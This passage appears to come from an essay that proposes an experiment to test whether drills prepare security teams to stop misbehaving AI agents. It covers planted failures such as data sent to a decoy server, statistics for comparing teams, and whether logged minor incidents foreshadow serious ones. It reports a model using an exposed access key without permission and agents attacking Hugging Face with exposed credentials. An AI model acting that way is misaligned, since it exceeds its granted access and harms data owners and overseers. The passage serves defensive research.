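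Security staff then use a newer model to plant failures in all 12 teams' work. For example, a scripted agent might try to send data to a decoy server. Only some of the planted failures resemble the ones the teams practiced on. Response time is measured from the first signal a team could have noticed until the agent stops. Because some teams may never notice, the company should compare the share of failures stopped within 30 minutes as well as the average time. Records of real incidents can't provide this measure because they leave out the failures that nobody found.

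If practice made no difference, the practiced team would be faster in all six pairs only 1 time in 64, or about 1.6 percent. It would be faster in at least five pairs 7 times in 64, or about 11 percent. An experiment this small can therefore detect only a very consistent effect, and several companies would have to combine their results to find a smaller one.

Staff should know that drills happen but not when, and they should treat every alarm as real. Otherwise someone may dismiss a real break-in as a drill. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff did something similar when they traced an alert to a hacking test and let the run continue. OpenAI already has part of what this experiment needs. Its technical report describes adding decoys that trigger an alarm and automated programs that probe its defenses. Those check whether an alarm goes off, and a planted failure would also check whether anyone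 acts on it.

The last measure is the share of serious incidents whose cause the company had already logged. At least three of the six minor incidents that OpenAI published in September had a discovery date of May 25, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. That was 47 days before the Hugging Face break-in began. In one of them, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county used an exposed access key without permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also used exposed credentials, so a reviewer would probably count this cause as already known.

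In hindsight, reviewers can too easily match almost any incident to something similar in a long log. They should therefore also compare the log with invented incidents, without knowing which are real. If they find a match for eight in ten real incidents and seven in ten invented ones, the log contained little real warning. A low share of matches among real incidents is harder to interpret, because the company may have removed the causes it knew about, or its minor failures may have had little to do with its serious ones.

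The company should decide before the experiment what would count as failure. These results would be evidence against preparedness:

- Practiced teams are no faster than the others at stopping unfamiliar failures, even if they are faster with familiar ones.
- Fixes work in the original situation but mostly fail when the new model can take another route.
- Serious incidents keep having causes that the company had logged and not repaired.
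- Practiced teams let more real alarms pass than the others do.

The last result would be the most worrying, because it would mean practice had made teams more tolerant of danger. Good results would be less conclusive, since security staff can only plant failures they have thought of and know how to stop.
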